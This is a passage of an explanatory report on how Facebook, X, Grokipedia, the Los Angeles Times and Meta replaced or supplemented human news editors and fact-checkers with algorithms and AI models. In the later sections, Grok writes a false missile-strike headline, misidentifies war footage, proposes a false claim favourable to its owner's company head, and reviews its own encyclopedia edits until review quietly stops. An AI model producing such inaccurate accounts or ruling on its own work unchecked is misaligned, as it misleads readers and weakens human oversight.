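A different complaint had better support. Former curators told Gizmodo that a story covered only by conservative outlets such as Breitbart or Newsmax had to wait until a mainstream outlet such as CNN covered it too. The rule treats every story alike, but it holds back more conservative stories if mainstream newsrooms are slower to cover them. Jay Rosen, a professor of journalism, suggests in The Baron's *Newsfeed saga unmasks the human face of Facebook* that the curators had no power in the company and feared embarrassing mistakes, so they kept to stories that major organisations had published. Conservative stories might then be missing "for reasons of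 bureaucracy more than bias". Porter's officials adopted fixed rules for similar reasons, since they too had little authority and much to fear.

Facebook's first response made things worse. Its head of search, Tom Stocky, said the company did not artificially insert stories into the list. Two days later the Guardian published the curators' guidelines, and Facebook acknowledged that some topics came from news headlines rather than users' conversations. Gizmodo's *Facebook Admits Its Trending Section Includes Topics Not Actually Trending on Facebook* quotes a former curator who called Stocky's statement "bullshit". Facebook had told users that the list reflected what was popular, so when they learned that an editorial team existed, it looked like a secret, whatever the team's politics.

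On 10 May, John Thune, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. According to the committee's *Thune Seeks Answers from Facebook on Political Manipulation Allegations*, he asked for a list of every story that curators had removed or inserted since January 2014, and for the number of excluded stories that represented conservative views. He did not ask Facebook to replace the curators. The Week's *The secret nefarious plot behind Facebook's big outreach effort to conservatives*, drawing on a later Wired investigation, reports that Thune's displeasure was the company's biggest concern because his committee oversees the Federal Trade Commission.

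### What Facebook told the Senate

Facebook replied on 23 May. Its investigators had interviewed all current curators and some former ones, and examined more than 600 decisions on the topics named in the press. They could not confirm any specific allegations. Curators had accepted Ted Cruz as a topic more than 160 times and Scott Walker nearly three dozen times.

The investigators also analysed more than 3,000 decisions from the previous 90 days. They classed a topic as liberal or conservative by the politics that people posting about it had declared on their profiles. Curators had accepted, rejected and boosted liberal and conservative topics at "virtually identical" rates, and favoured topics that were popular with both sides.

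The letter is better evidence than Gizmodo's, but Facebook was investigating itself and gave no rates. The tally for Cruz means little unless we know how often curators rejected the topic. Current contractors also had an obvious reason to tell their client they had seen no bias. The 90 days began in February 2016, so the comparison could not show much about earlier practice.

Facebook found an earlier rule that could have caused some of the omissions. Until July 2015, curators could not accept a topic unless the first 12 posts users would see about it included one from a news organisation, a primary source, or a verified profile or page. Facebook conceded that this might have delayed or blocked topics that the major outlets were not covering.

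The comedian Steven Crowder, one of the names in the log, is an example of how that could happen. In April 2015 he posted a hidden-camera video about trying to buy a cake for a same-sex wedding from a Muslim-owned bakery. In messages that Facebook recovered, a curator recommended the topic to colleagues as "news we need" but said the posts attached to it were not yet good enough. The curator also worried that the video might be months old, and Crowder never made the list.

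Facebook concluded that there had been no systematic bias, but it could not rule out unintentional bias or isolated acts of bias by individual curators. No investigation of thousands of human decisions could have ruled these out. A company that wants to be able to say that no employee acted on a political motive will always find this answer unsatisfactory, and the simplest remedy is to let employees make fewer decisions.

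### The checks that went first

In the same letter, Facebook announced that it would stop using the list of a thousand outlets, the list of ten and the feed of news headlines. It would also end the boost for stories that led the news. A public summary, *Response to Chairman John Thune's letter on Trending Topics* (Stretch, 2016), presented all the reforms as a way to improve the product and "minimize risks where human judgment is involved".

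That reason does not fit the lists very well, because checking whether three outlets on a list have reported a story takes little judgment. The lists were a fixed rule of the kind that officials under attack usually adopt. Facebook did not say why it dropped them, but a likely reason is that conservatives regarded most of the big outlets as liberal, so a rule that relied on those outlets looked partisan even when curators followed it exactly.

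Curators could set a topic aside if it came from an unreliable or satirical source. Facebook found that they had rarely rejected topics on the ground that a source was "unreliable", and saw no political bias when they did. It still decided to remove this ground from the guidelines, because it gave curators more discretion than the company had intended.

Three months before the August dismissals, Facebook had agreed to give up its standard list of trustworthy outlets and its curators' right to call a source untrustworthy. But the curators still chose the article for each topic and were still instructed to verify stories, for example by checking Google News.

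Thune was largely satisfied. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Thune Statement on Facebook Response to Questions About “Trending Topics” Bias Allegations*, he said that the system had relied on human judgment "more than previously acknowledged", praised the steps to reduce the risk of individual bias, and said that the goal was transparency, not regulation. Zuckerberg had also met prominent conservatives, including the broadcaster Glenn Beck, who wrote an admiring essay afterwards. Facebook was therefore not responding to an unanswered Senate demand when it went further in August.

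### The dismissals of 26 August

On Friday 26 August Facebook announced that people would no longer write descriptions for the list. Users would see only a topic's name, such as "NASA", and the number of people discussing it. If they clicked or hovered over the name, they would see a news article that an algorithm had picked, with an excerpt from its text.

In its announcement, *Search FYI*, Facebook said it was making the change mainly to offer the list to more people in more countries, which would be hard if somebody had to summarise every topic. It said it had always hoped to automate the work but was doing so sooner because of "feedback" from earlier in the year. It also mentioned the allegations of bias, repeated that it had found no evidence of systematic bias, and said the changes would let its team "make fewer individual decisions about topics". In the Reuters report *Facebook changes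 'Trending' feature to rely less on human editors*, Abutaleb (2016) described the change as the company's latest attempt in recent months to stress its neutrality.

The company did not mention dismissals, but according to Quartz's *Facebook is trying to get rid of bias in Trending news*, the editorial contractors learned at four o'clock that they had lost their jobs and had to leave the building by five. Engineers took over the checking. Quartz put the number of contractors at 15 to 18, and Gizmodo's *Facebook’s Trending News Is A Total Mess* put it at 15 or more. Lichterman (2016), writing for the Nieman Lab, counted 26 editors and curators.

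Facebook's motive is unusually well documented. The company itself connected the change to the bias allegations and to its wish for fewer human decisions. The plan predated the allegations. Before they appeared, curators had told Gizmodo that they felt they were training a machine to replace them, and that Facebook had already let go at least eight of a team of about 20 that year. Facebook admitted that the allegations led it to make the change sooner. Cost cannot explain much of the hurry, since a couple of dozen contractors' wages were trivial to a company worth about $350 billion.

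Later events give little support to a more serious rival explanation, that Facebook removed the editors so it could expand Trending Topics to more countries. Trending Topics was available in only five countries when Facebook closed it in 2018. This does not prove that expansion was an excuse, since the company may have intended to expand and then lost interest.

The Washington Post's *Facebook has repeatedly trended fake news since firing its human editors* describes the new checking team's much simpler instructions. The engineers had to accept every topic that had at least three recent articles, from any source, or one recent article with at least five related posts. The old team could reject the article that the algorithm had chosen if it was biased, clickbait or irrelevant, but the new team did not vet the links.

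People were still making decisions after the change, and some of the most important ones were hidden. The Social Media Collective (2016), a group of researchers who study online platforms, had pointed out in May that engineers make many choices when they design any trending algorithm. Someone had decided that three articles were enough and that it didn't matter who had written them.

### Megyn Kelly under the old rules and the new

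The false story claimed that Fox News had fired Megyn Kelly, one of its presenters, for secretly supporting Hillary Clinton, the Democratic candidate for president. It met the conditions for the list over the weekend of 27 and 28 August, and on Monday morning Facebook was still showing it to anyone who looked up why Kelly was trending.

Gadgets 360's *Three Days After Removing Human Editors, Facebook Is Already Trending Fake News*, a reprint of a Washington Post report, traces the story's origin. Vanity Fair had published a genuine article about Kelly's contract, in which an anonymous executive at a rival network suggested that Fox might be able to keep only one of its two stars, Kelly or Bill O'Reilly. A site called Conservative 101 turned this into three paragraphs claiming that O'Reilly was about to get rid of Kelly. A second site copied the post, and a third, Ending the Fed, copied it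 from the second. All three used the same "BREAKING" headline, and Facebook's algorithm selected Ending the Fed's version.

| | Rules before May 2016 | Rules after 26 August 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Is there enough coverage? | Curators needed three outlets from the approved list before they could state the dismissal as fact. | Three recent articles from any source were enough, and the three copies supplied them. |
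| Is the source reliable? | A curator could set the topic aside because of an unreliable source. | The guidelines no longer allowed this. |
| Which article do users see? | A curator chose it and could reject the algorithm's choice. | An algorithm chose it and nobody vetted the link. |
| What do users read first? | They saw a neutral headline and summary by a curator. | They saw the article's own headline and an excerpt. |

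The old rules would probably have stopped the story at several points. Fox had not dismissed Kelly, so three established newsrooms were unlikely to report that it had. But "Megyn Kelly" might well have stayed on the list, because people were discussing the contract. A curator could have kept the topic and linked it to the Vanity Fair article. The new team could accept or reject a topic but could not choose the article.

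Justin Osofsky, Facebook's vice president of global operations, said in a statement printed by The Washington Times (2016) that the review team had accepted the topic, "thinking it was a real-world topic", and had later looked at it again and decided it was a hoax. Associated Press' *Facebook changes to Trending Topics questioned after blunder* (2016) likewise reports that people were still screening topics and had mistaken this one for real news. Some press reports still blamed the algorithm alone. The Washington Times, despite printing Osofsky's statement, wrote that Facebook's system had approved the article automatically.

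The hoax got through even though a person was at the right point in the process to stop it. Facebook had removed the discretion to ask whether a well-shared story was true. It had also replaced journalists with engineers, and a journalist might have wondered why only three obscure sites had such a big scoop, or noticed that one of them misspelled Kelly's name. No evidence separates the effect of the weaker rules from that of the team's inexperience. But the same team identified the hoax once it checked the articles for accuracy, which suggests that inexperience was not the whole explanation. Facebook also told the Post that the topic had met the conditions for acceptance because there were enough relevant articles about it.

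Another topic that weekend, "#McChicken", led users to stories about a man who had filmed himself using a McDonald's sandwich in a sex act. Facebook apologised for the Kelly story but defended this topic because it reflected a real event and broke no content policy, and the topic did comply with the new rules.

### What the Washington Post found

The Washington Post checked whether the Kelly story was an isolated error by recording every story that trended on four Facebook accounts during working hours from 31 August to 22 September. Over those 17 weekdays, it found five stories that were "indisputably fake" and three that were "profoundly inaccurate", or about one such story every two weekdays.

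A curator would have rejected some of these stories in seconds. On 8 September the list promoted an article about magical features in the new iPhone, from a site whose address contained the words "faking news". About a week later it promoted a story about the Buffalo Bills, an American football team, from the satirical site SportsPickle. Between the two, just before the fifteenth anniversary of the attacks of 11 September 2001, it promoted a tabloid article claiming that the attacks were a "controlled demolition". According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Facebook's news algorithm promotes 9/11 'truther' article*, Facebook responded by temporarily removing the whole topic. Because nobody was choosing the articles, Facebook had to take down a legitimate subject to get rid of a bad link.

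Other stories were harder to screen. On 31 August, a story trended about a Clemson University administrator who had supposedly made a man leave campus for praying. The university denied it, and the Post called the story thinly sourced. An overworked curator could have approved it.

The Post warned that its results were not conclusive. Facebook personalised the list, so the Post's four accounts showed only some of what trended, and the reporters did not watch at night or at weekends. The Post therefore probably undercounted the false stories. It also gave no total for the stories it logged, so nobody can work out an error rate.

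The lack of a baseline is a bigger problem. The Post started counting after the curators had left and had no similar record from when they ran the list. The curators must have made mistakes too. The Awl's *If You Trend It, They Will Click* quotes an instruction in the curators' leaked guidelines to assume that every pending topic was real "until proven otherwise". The approaching presidential election might also have made hoaxes more common on the list under any system. The audit therefore shows that the new process let through obvious fakes, but not how many more there were than before.

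Other evidence makes a large increase likely. A Facebook tool called Signal showed trending topics before and after approval. The Post described the unapproved list as an indecipherable mass of place names, sports teams and conspiracies, so the editors had been removing a great deal of rubbish. A former member of the team said the fake stories had been "beyond predictable" to anyone who knew how the product worked in practice.

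Facebook gave no sign that it would restore the old instructions. It said it was working on detecting hoaxes and satire faster, and an executive spoke of adding automated filters like those in the News Feed. Fear of new accusations may have played a part. Uproxx reports that Wired later found, from nearly a dozen current and former employees, that the most important effect of the Trending controversy was to make the company wary. In Uproxx's summary, Facebook's leaders were so afraid of seeming biased against conservatives that they failed to act on a flood of fake pro-Trump news before the election. This account relies on the memories of unnamed insiders, and Uproxx may have put the point more strongly than they did.

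### The redesign of 2017 and the end of the list

In January 2017 Facebook brought back a form of corroboration. Cathcart (2017) explained in *Continuing Our Updates to Trending* that a single popular post or article had previously been enough to make a topic trend. The algorithm would now look at how many publishers were posting articles about the same subject and how much attention those articles received as a group. Facebook suggested that this might also help keep out hoaxes. It put a publisher's headline under each topic, the feature users had requested most, and stopped personalising the list, so everyone in a region saw the same topics.

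The old check had also counted outlets, but only those on a list that somebody had compiled. Under the new one, outlets that had merely copied a claim could count as confirming it. In June 2017, one of only two items in Trending's science section was the headline "NASA Ready to Declare Alien Life, Says Hacker Group – Anonymous", from an Indian news network. NASA told Fortune magazine that it had no such announcement planned. *Alien Life Story Proves Facebook ‘Trending’ Section Needs Better Curation* (Hackett, 2017) points out that the Daily Mail, the Independent and other outlets had also covered the claim, all because of one video on an unofficial Anonymous channel.

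The old three-outlet rule might not have caught this story either, since established newspapers had run it and the headline was literally true. A website using the Anonymous name had said that aliens were coming. Counting publishers can't replace the discretion a curator could have used to leave the story out because it was silly, or to write a headline that mentioned NASA's denial.

Complaints continued about what the list included and what it left out, according to CJR's *Facebook kills its Trending Topics feature* (2018). In June 2018 Facebook announced that it would shut the list down. Hardiman (2018), in *Removing Trending From Facebook*, said that people had found it less and less useful, and that it had produced less than 1.5% of the clicks Facebook sent to news publishers. CJR doubted that this was the only reason, given how much trouble the list had caused. Low use is still a believable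 reason, and no insider or document has contradicted it. This doesn't show that automation made the list unpopular, because Facebook published no comparable figures from when curators ran it.

Facebook was testing features to replace Trending Topics, including a "breaking news" label that 80 publishers could attach to their own posts. Associated Press' *Facebook kills 'trending' topics, tests breaking news label* describes this as a subtle shift towards letting news organisations make the editorial decisions. Journalists would again decide what counted as important news on Facebook, but they would work for the publishers instead of Facebook.

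## What happened when AI took over editors' work at X, Grokipedia and the Los Angeles Times?

In 2016, Facebook's algorithm could only pick articles that other people had written. A language model can also write the headline and summary, so it can take over more of an editor's job. Elon Musk and Patrick Soon-Shiong, two owners who thought the media leaned left, have since given this kind of work to AI models, though not always because of concerns about bias.

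### Twitter's curation team

Twitter's trending topics used to puzzle people because an algorithm listed words that many users were posting, often with no clue why. According to Mashable's *Elon Musk's X pushed a fake headline about Iran attacking Israel* (2024), Twitter set up a team of editors in 2020 to explain the trends, and a year later brought in the news agencies Reuters and the Associated Press to help. The team monitored trends by hand, and for each one it might attach a representative tweet, write a title and description, or compile a collection of posts.

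Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and dismissed the team in the mass layoffs that began a few days later. The written explanations disappeared.

The documented motive for dismissing Twitter's curators is financial. *Twitter's content 'curation' team axed amid mass layoffs*, in the conservative news site The Post Millennial, quotes a company email that called the cuts necessary to put Twitter "on a healthy path". Musk complained at the time of a massive drop in revenue, which he blamed on activists who were pressing advertisers to leave. That grievance was political, but it concerned advertisers, not the curators. The layoffs also reached far beyond the people who handled news, and Musk did not replace the editors with anything, including a supposedly neutral machine, for 17 months. He may well have thought them biased, but the evidence that he dismissed them for that reason is weak.

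In 2024 X, as Musk had renamed Twitter, brought the explanations back, using Grok, the chatbot made by his AI company xAI, instead of hiring editors again. Commercial reasons are enough to explain this choice too, since Grok cost less than a newsroom and X was promoting it heavily. Musk's hostility to the established press would have made a team that relied on Reuters even less attractive to him, but X didn't give that as a reason in anything it published about the feature.

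### How copied posts became a headline

X began rolling out the new feature on 4 April 2024. The sidebar of X's main page displayed trending stories, each with a headline, a short summary and a selection of users' posts. One of that day's headlines, "Iran Strikes Tel Aviv with Heavy Missiles", was false.

Mashable reconstructed what had happened from the posts its reporters could see and X's description of the feature. A number of accounts with blue check marks had posted the same text about an attack, alongside an unverified video of explosions. X's algorithm detected the sudden increase in posts and created a page for a possible news story. Grok then turned the posts into a headline and an official-looking account.

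A blue check mark once meant that Twitter had confirmed who somebody was. By 2024 anyone could have one for a monthly fee, and subscribers could earn money from posts that drew a lot of attention. This made it easy to produce the repetition that the system treated as a sign of news. Repetition had caused a similar failure at Facebook, where three copies of one article were enough to get the false Megyn Kelly story past the company's new rules.

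The story was believable because Israel had bombed Iran's embassy in Syria earlier that week, killing two generals, and people expected retaliation. A member of the old curation team would have had the same reason to believe it, but would probably have looked for a news agency report. If neither Reuters nor the Associated Press had reported a missile attack on Tel Aviv, the story would have been hard to believe. X's only safeguard was a line of small print warning readers that Grok could make mistakes and asking them to verify what it wrote.

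The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists Mashable's article as the only report in its entry *Grok AI on X Created and Promoted False Iran Missile Strike News*. One false headline on the first day is not enough to show how often the summaries were wrong, and there is no comparable record of the curators' mistakes.

### Grok as a fact-checker

In March 2025 X let all its users question Grok by tagging it under a post, and many began using it to check facts. To measure how well this worked, the Digital Forensic Research Lab, which investigates online disinformation, examined about 130,000 of Grok's posts about the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran in *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war*. Nearly half of the posts dealt with misinformation and verification.

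One test case was an AI-generated video of a ruined airport, which had over 6.8 million views. Users asked Grok about it 353 times and got 312 answers. At first, 31% of the answers said that the video showed real damage at Tel Aviv's airport. Others placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran, and Grok sometimes gave contradictory answers within the same minute. The answers improved once X labelled the video with a community note, a correction that users write and rate. Grok cited the note 67 times as evidence that the video was fake, so a good part of the improvement came from people.

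Grok did better with a rumour that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent and safe in Israel. DFRLab looked at more than 170 of its answers and found that they consistently said the claim could not be verified.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and mentions of Grok on X rose that day to 1.8 million, from a daily average of 1.27 million. On 5 March Musk advised people to use Grok to "fact check and ask questions about any post". *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking*, from Ireland's public broadcaster RTÉ, collects some of the results. When users asked about a video that supposedly showed a building in Tel Aviv burning after an Iranian missile attack, Grok's replies confirmed this, although the building was Glasgow's Central Station.

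Grok also misidentified real footage. It said a video of fires along a Tehran boulevard showed a 2017 wildfire in Los Angeles, and did not correct this after X's head of product told it to take account of a community note. It attributed footage of a bombed girls' school in Minab, where at least 160 people died, to a 2021 attack in Kabul. Some users were already claiming that the Minab footage was propaganda, and a mistake like this gives them something to cite.

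RTÉ chose these cases because Grok got them wrong, so they cannot be used to estimate an error rate. They do suggest where some of the errors came from. When asked how it handled topics like Iran, Grok replied that it looked for agreement among news agencies but gave priority to live posts on X that came from verified accounts or had high engagement. A chatbot's description of its own workings is poor evidence, but if this one was accurate, Grok was still relying in 2026 on the same signals that had produced the Tel Aviv headline two years earlier.

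### An encyclopedia without editors

Musk had openly accused Wikipedia of bias, calling it "Wokepedia" and an extension of "legacy media propaganda", and he launched Grokipedia on 27 October 2025 as the remedy. Wikipedia's volunteers carried on as before, so Grokipedia competed with human editors without displacing any of them.

Almost a million people edit Wikipedia each year. They argue over wording on public discussion pages, and their rules require a published source for each claim. They also rate how far to trust several hundred frequently disputed sources. On Grokipedia, Grok writes the articles and readers can only suggest changes. Musk said the method was to have Grok go through Wikipedia's million most popular articles and "add, modify, and delete" (Adair, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*).

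Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, compared nearly all of the 885,279 entries that Grokipedia had at launch with the Wikipedia articles of the same title. They cut each article into overlapping passages and used a model to turn every passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The similarity of two passages with vectors **a** and **b** is then

similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (‖**a**‖ ‖**b**‖),

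which equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. A score of 0.90 means that two passages are close in meaning, but not that they share 90% of their words. The measure can also miss a small change of wording that alters the slant of a sentence.

About 56% of the entries carried a notice that Grok had adapted them from Wikipedia. Their average similarity to Wikipedia was 0.90, compared with 0.77 for the other entries. Some passages were identical, including a grammatical error in the article on an Indian power station.

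Grok rewrote political entries more heavily. Entries on topics that Wikipedia lists as controversial had an average similarity of 0.73, against 0.82 for other entries, and 93% of the controversial entries lacked the notice. Wikipedia's article on media bias in the United States opens with the history of partisan newspapers, while Grokipedia's article defined the subject as an "empirically observed left-liberal slant" in the major outlets.

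### Where the citations came from

Grokipedia cited about twice as many sources as Wikipedia at launch, but its sources were less reliable on average. Triedman and Mantzarlis graded both sites' sources using the reliability ratings that Wikipedia's editors keep.

| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to "generally reliable" sources | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to "generally unreliable" sources | 2.9% | 5.4% |
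| Articles with at least one "blacklisted" source | 0.6% | 5.5% |

Among entries on controversial topics, 21.7% of Grokipedia's cited a blacklisted source, compared with 2.0% of Wikipedia's, according to DiResta in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*.

Musk could fairly object that this comparison judges Grokipedia by the standards of the people he accuses of bias. Triedman also works part-time as a contractor for a company in the Wikimedia group, though he did this research independently of it. But a second set of ratings, which outside researchers had built by combining several expert assessments of news sites, gave much the same result. On that scale, 27.4% of Wikipedia's citations and 21.3% of Grokipedia's were to the better sources, and the share to the worst sources was three times as high on Grokipedia. Neither set of ratings covers most of the sources the two encyclopedias cite.

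The finding that drew the most attention was that Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times, while Wikipedia cited neither. Stormfront accounted for roughly one in a million of Grokipedia's more than 40 million citations, so a typical reader would never have come across it. The citations reveal more about Grokipedia's process, because apparently nobody had excluded Stormfront, which takes one line in a list of banned sites.

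Grok also cited itself. About a thousand citations led to conversations that users had with it and shared on X. One of these conversations, cited for a sentence near the top of the entry on Guy Verhofstadt, a former prime minister of Belgium, began with a user asking Grok to "dig up some dirt" on him. This is a slower version of the Tel Aviv problem, since a user's leading question could end up as a source in a reference work.

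Other findings were more favourable. Indicator's *Grokipedia cites a Nazi forum and fringe conspiracy websites*, a summary of the same research, also reports that Grokipedia often matched Wikipedia in content and source quality because it had copied so much. Some of the rewriting helped readers. For example, Wikipedia listed the Canadian actress Ellen David's film roles in one very long sentence, which Grokipedia replaced with a readable summary and a table. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (Hadad, Loru and colleagues, 2026) mapped who does what to whom in articles on American politics, geopolitics and conspiracy theories, and found that the two encyclopedias mostly gave the same account. They differed only on some topics, in how much praise or conflict the opening sections contained.

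### Which encyclopedia is more neutral?

The quality of an encyclopedia's sources alone cannot show whether it is politically biased. Vlahos, Bied and De Bie tested for bias directly in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, an audit from July 2026. They examined 1,394 politicians who had served in governments around the world between 2016 and 2023 and had an article in both encyclopedias. Political scientists had already scored the politicians' parties on nine dimensions, such as economic policy, immigration and LGBT equality.

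Four language models, Claude, DeepSeek, Grok and Mistral, then rated every article from −2 (strongly biased against the politician) to +2 (strongly biased in favour). On average, they rated 39% of Grokipedia's articles and 29.7% of Wikipedia's as biased in either direction. All four, including Grok, which had written Grokipedia, found more bias in it than in Wikipedia.

The gap between Grokipedia and Wikipedia depends a lot on which model judges the articles. Claude rated only 15% of Grokipedia's articles and 35% of Wikipedia's as neutral, while DeepSeek rated 84% and 90% as neutral. Without Claude, the average share of biased articles falls to about 24% for Grokipedia and 18% for Wikipedia. Grokipedia still has the larger share, but the gap shrinks from nine percentage points to six.

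Vlahos and colleagues next estimated how a rating changed with the politician's views. For each encyclopedia they fitted an equation of the form

rating = α + β₁x₁ + … + β₉x₉ + an adjustment for the judge,

where x₁ to x₉ are the scores of the politician's party and each β is the change in rating that goes with a rise of one standard deviation in that score. For Grokipedia, the largest β was 0.22, for right-wing economic views. Support for LGBT equality had a β of −0.10, so Grokipedia treated socially liberal politicians somewhat less kindly. On Wikipedia, support for LGBT equality had a β of 0.08 and openness to immigration 0.04, and economic views made no significant difference.

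These shifts are small on a five-point scale. But the equation accounted for 22% of the variation in Grokipedia's ratings and only 6% in Wikipedia's, so a politician's ideology mattered more to their portrayal in Grokipedia than in Wikipedia.

Musk's complaint about Wikipedia had some basis. The audit found that Wikipedia leaned slightly towards social liberals, and Vlahos and colleagues cite earlier research that found its articles somewhat more negative in tone about public figures on the right than about those on the left. Other scholars they cite trace Wikipedia's bias partly to its editors, who are disproportionately young, white, Western and male. On this evidence, though, Grokipedia has a stronger slant than Wikipedia, mostly in the opposite direction.

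The weakest part of the audit is its use of models as judges. No human raters checked their verdicts, and the models may have learned from Wikipedia what a neutral article sounds like. The definition of neutrality in their instructions also drew on Wikipedia's policy. When the researchers removed that definition for a sample of 100 pairs, 86% of the ratings did not change. This addresses the concern about the definition, but not the concern about what the models had already learned from Wikipedia.

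### Grokipedia after a year

Some findings from Grokipedia's launch are already out of date. It now has over 6 million articles, and the average length of the entries in the neutrality audit fell from about 15,500 words in the first version to 6,500 by March 2026.

Grokipedia also relies on different sources from Wikipedia, and they are not clearly better. Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert (2026), in *Epistemic Substitution*, compared 1,000 pairs of heavily edited articles in September 2026. Grokipedia now gave 22 citations per 1,000 words, against Wikipedia's 34. Academic works made up about 10% of Grokipedia's citations and 27% of Wikipedia's, while the share going to posts and other material by private individuals was nearly five times as large on Grokipedia. The study classified each work separately, so it could count the scholarly books that Wikipedia's editors cite through Google Books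 or the Internet Archive. A count of websites misses those books. By that measure Grokipedia had seemed more scholarly at launch, with 19 academic sites among its 100 most cited, against Wikipedia's two. Mehdizadeh and colleagues stress that their categories describe types of source, not quality.

CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) reports that by early 2026 Grok was ruling on suggested changes to Grokipedia and had come to make over three-quarters of them itself. It accepted two-thirds of its own suggestions, slightly less than the 70% it accepted from people. Some of its rejections looked sensible. For instance, it declined to add a congresswoman's spat with a television host to her entry because the matter was trivial. But it also suggested adding to Musk's entry that the files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein had never mentioned Musk, a day after the release of a batch that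 mentioned him several times.

DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, examined over 34,000 Grokipedia pages and found no decision on any suggested edit after late April 2026. By August, 13,002 suggestions were awaiting review, including requests to record that SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, had sold shares to the public in June. The log of past edits had also become unreliable after a mass rewrite in March, listing many accepted changes as rejected even where the new wording was still in the article. DiResta and Robertson still thought many of the articles were thorough and well structured, and saw promise in an AI-assisted encyclopedia that kept people involved.

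Grok began checking some articles and handling suggestions again in late September, according to CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026). In November, Adair, who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, read his own entry. It was labelled "fact-checked by Grok" but contained 32 errors, and a second entry had merged him with a baseball player of the same name. Wikipedia's article on him had no errors, but it dwelt on trivial episodes and left out all criticism of his work. Adair thought Grokipedia was better at finding obscure material and could add balance where an article lacked it. His comparison covers only one person, though few people are better qualified to check those articles.

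### The Los Angeles Times adds a second opinion

The Los Angeles Times kept its editors but published AI commentary that they had not seen. Its billionaire owner, Patrick Soon-Shiong, had stopped the paper from endorsing Kamala Harris for president in October 2024. He said afterwards that its opinion writers leaned heavily to the left, and in December he announced plans for a "bias meter". It launched as Insights on 3 March 2025, and Soon-Shiong told readers in a letter that more varied viewpoints would support the paper's journalism. Countering bias is therefore a well-documented motive. Insights replaced nobody, so saving money cannot have been the aim, and the newsroom's union complained that the paper should have spent the money on journalists.

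Insights accompanied columns, reviews and other articles with a point of view, but not ordinary news reports. One AI system rated each article's politics on a scale from left to right. Another summarised its argument and listed opposing views, with links to sources. Outside firms supplied both systems, and readers saw a note that the paper's journalists did not create or edit the material. To publish another side of an argument, an opinion editor has to find someone willing to make it and decide whether it deserves the space, whereas Insights added opposing views automatically.

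Insights, the Los Angeles Times's AI tool, went wrong within a day. The columnist Gustavo Arellano had written about the centenary of a vote in Anaheim, California, that removed members of the Ku Klux Klan from the city council. The opposing views that Insights generated for the column included a point that some local histories had presented the Klan of the 1920s as a product of "white Protestant culture" reacting to social change, rather than as an explicitly hate-driven movement. Other journalists read the passage as a defence of the Klan. The paper removed Insights from that column but kept it on others.

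Arellano thought the AI had a point, because people in the area had been playing down the Klan for a century. The AI's sentence also said that such accounts minimised the threat. The statement may well have been correct, but it was wrong to present it as an opposing view to a column against the Klan. The sociologist Gaye Tuchman had seen reporters protect themselves by finding someone who disagreed with whatever a senator said. Insights automated that routine without an editor to notice when a column didn't need an opposing view.

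### Missing checks and a new slant

None of the three systems had anyone responsible for judging, before publication, whether a source belonged where it was used. X relied on subscribers who were repeating one another. Grokipedia drew on almost anything, including Grok's own conversations. The Los Angeles Times used a defensible source but placed it where its use could not be justified. Better models will make fewer plainly factual mistakes, such as mistaking Glasgow for Tel Aviv. But they will still have to give some sources more weight than others, which is what the critics and the editors were originally arguing about.

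Facebook had faced the same problem in 2016, when it dropped its list of approved news outlets. Wikipedia's list of reliable sources attracts similar complaints, and Grokipedia did without it. That left the choice of sources to a model and the people who train and instruct it. In July 2025, for example, xAI told Grok to assume that viewpoints taken from the media were biased. Vlahos and colleagues could not establish whether Grokipedia's slant came from Grok's training or its instructions, but xAI controls both. At the Los Angeles Times, suppliers' software determined where the political centre was.

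The slant also became harder to challenge. A reader who thinks a Wikipedia article is unfair can look up who wrote a disputed sentence and argue with them in public, sometimes successfully. For five months of 2026, a reader with the same complaint about Grokipedia could only fill in a form and wait for a response.

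## What replaced the fact-checkers whom Meta called biased?

Users wrote the community note that helped Grok identify the fake airport video, and other users voted to show it. A few months earlier, Meta had decided to replace its American fact-checkers with the same system on Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

Mark Zuckerberg announced the change on 7 January 2025, thirteen days before Donald Trump returned to the presidency. In a video that Singman (2025) reported for Fox News, he promised to "get rid of fact-checkers" and introduce a system modelled on X's Community Notes, with the same name. He said the fact-checkers had been too politically biased and had destroyed more trust than they created.

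### A retreat from automation too

Meta had started the fact-checking programme in 2016, the same year Trending Topics promoted hoaxes. LatamChequea (2026), a network of 47 Latin American fact-checking organisations, describes how the programme worked. Organisations certified by the International Fact-Checking Network examined posts that might be false and rated them against the evidence. Meta then decided whether to show each post to fewer people, add context, or notify those who had shared it.

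Zuckerberg also announced that Meta would move its policy and moderation staff from California to Texas, where he thought people would worry less about their bias. In *Let's fact-check Mark Zuckerberg's fact-checking announcement* (2025), Alexios Mantzarlis, a former director of the International Fact-Checking Network, suspected that this was misleading and pointed out that most of the moderators might already be in Texas. Either way, the move was aimed at perceived neutrality, since reviewers apply the same rules in both states.

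Meta dropped its outside fact-checkers and much of its automated moderation on the same day, which does not fit the pattern of machines replacing people. Its automated systems had been looking for violations of every kind. Zuckerberg restricted them to illegal content and severe violations such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation and fraud. For lesser offences, Meta would generally wait until a user reported the post. Platformer's *How Meta's take on Community Notes misses the mark* reports that the company had spent billions of dollars on these systems and was frustrated by how often they made mistakes. EFF (2025) agreed that automated flagging had caused many errors, and mentioned reports that Meta had been heavily censoring LGBTQ+ content. Meta began replacing reviewers with language models only later.

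The wish to escape a charge of bias is documented here, since Zuckerberg himself called the fact-checkers biased. Politics very probably mattered too. In *Meta to End Fact-Checking Program in Shift Ahead of Trump Term*, published in The New York Times, Isaac and Schleifer (2025) described the change as a sign that Meta was repositioning itself for the new presidency, and Platformer wrote that the company was scared of retribution from Trump. Meta kept its fact-checkers in other countries, which is easier to explain by American politics than by a general belief that fact-checking is biased.

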